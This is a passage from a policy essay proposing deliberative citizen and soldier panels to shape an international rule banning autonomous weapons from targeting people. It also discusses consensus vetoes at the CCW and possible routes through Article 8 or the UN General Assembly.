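An enemy that ignores the panel's rule may gain an advantage, and Thumfart himself doubts that a general ban would stop malicious states or armed groups. The size of the advantage depends on the rule. If a person had to approve every shot of a ship's missile defence, an incoming missile could sink the ship before the crew responded. Forbidding autonomous attacks on people would be less of a disadvantage in most places, but it could still hurt an army whose radio links the enemy was jamming while infantry advanced. A panel should hear from soldiers who have faced that situation. It should also hear that armies already accept limits that their enemies break, such as the ban on murdering prisoners, which binds a state even when the other side violates it.

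Whoever chooses the participants in a deliberation can influence its outcome. Choosing some of them by lottery would make it harder for a ministry to fill a panel with its allies, but nobody has a complete list of a displaced population to draw names from. A humanitarian organisation trusted in the area could recruit a separate panel there and protect its members' identities. The organisers should also publish how many people declined and any reasons they gave, so that readers do not mistake the absence of the weapon's opponents for consent.

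Changing who takes part in deliberation cannot remove a veto. Løvold, whose organisation Lex International favours a treaty, describes how the veto worked on the last night of the Review Conference. A clear majority had earlier supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

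Panels could make it harder for other countries to hide like this, especially if their own citizens or officers had publicly supported the rule. Russia's government is unlikely to feel the same pressure. A panel that can send its conclusions only to a consensus body is therefore likely to disappoint its members. Before they begin, its organisers should identify another body that could adopt the rule.

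### From a panel question to a rule on attacking people

Suppose several governments want to know whether autonomous weapons should be allowed to attack people. They could put this question to a panel: "A munition will search a town for two hours. May it attack a person carrying a rifle if nobody has approved that attack?" Participants would rank four answers, which the organisers would show in random order, and say separately whether they could accept each of them:

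1. Never.
2. Only if a supervisor sees each person first and has time to stop the attack.
3. Only in a marked area that civilians have left.
4. Whenever the commander judged before launch that the attacks would be lawful.

One panel would consist of soldiers and operators, one of people who have lived in conflict zones, and one of citizens chosen by lottery in several countries. Each panel would go through a value deliberation and hear the same lawyers, engineers and witnesses. Control groups would rank the answers twice without discussion.

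Imagine that most members of the civilian panels choose "never", while many soldiers would also accept the marked area. Their reasons matter more than the totals. If the soldiers assume that an empty area stays empty, a witness could describe families who came back for their animals. If they still disagree after hearing this, the report should record it. A majority might then support a norm close to the one that the ICRC has proposed:

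"No state shall use an autonomous weapon system that selects people as targets, or selects them by means of objects they carry or wear."

The last clause prevents an army from claiming that its munition was attacking the rifle and that the person holding it was incidental. The norm would not restrict the ship's missile-defence gun. It would also permit an attack on a tank, although the crew would die without anyone having made a decision about each of them. The panels should discuss that case openly, because a tank's more stable legal status justifies treating tanks and people differently better than dignity does.

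Lawyers and engineers would next make the norm testable. The weapon's target library could contain no category for people, rifles or uniforms. In trials, the weapon would have to ignore armed people, people lying wounded and people riding motorcycles. It would also record everything it selected. National reviewers under Article 36 could check all this before purchase and after any software update that affected targeting.

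Any government could adopt the norm immediately in its own directive and contracts, which would protect people from that country's army and give other states a working example. To make the norm an international rule, a group of states could first propose it to the Geneva experts. If Russia or another party blocked it, the group could use Article 8 of the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends. The group would send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who would ask all the parties for their views. If 65 parties agreed, he would convene a conference open to every state.

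In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, so the required majority is within reach. But that text does not ban attacks on people, and some of the 66 might not support such a ban or a conference that the major powers opposed. Article 8 also provides for the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would probably argue that they still had a veto.

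The General Assembly is the more promising body if consensus fails. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by a large majority a few days later. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise draft the text at a conference and then ask the Assembly to adopt it. The treaty would bind only the states that joined. Each of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October would have to decide whether it wanted this particular rule. Publishing the panels' conclusions, including the soldiers' objections, would give their parliaments something specific to debate before ratifying the treaty.
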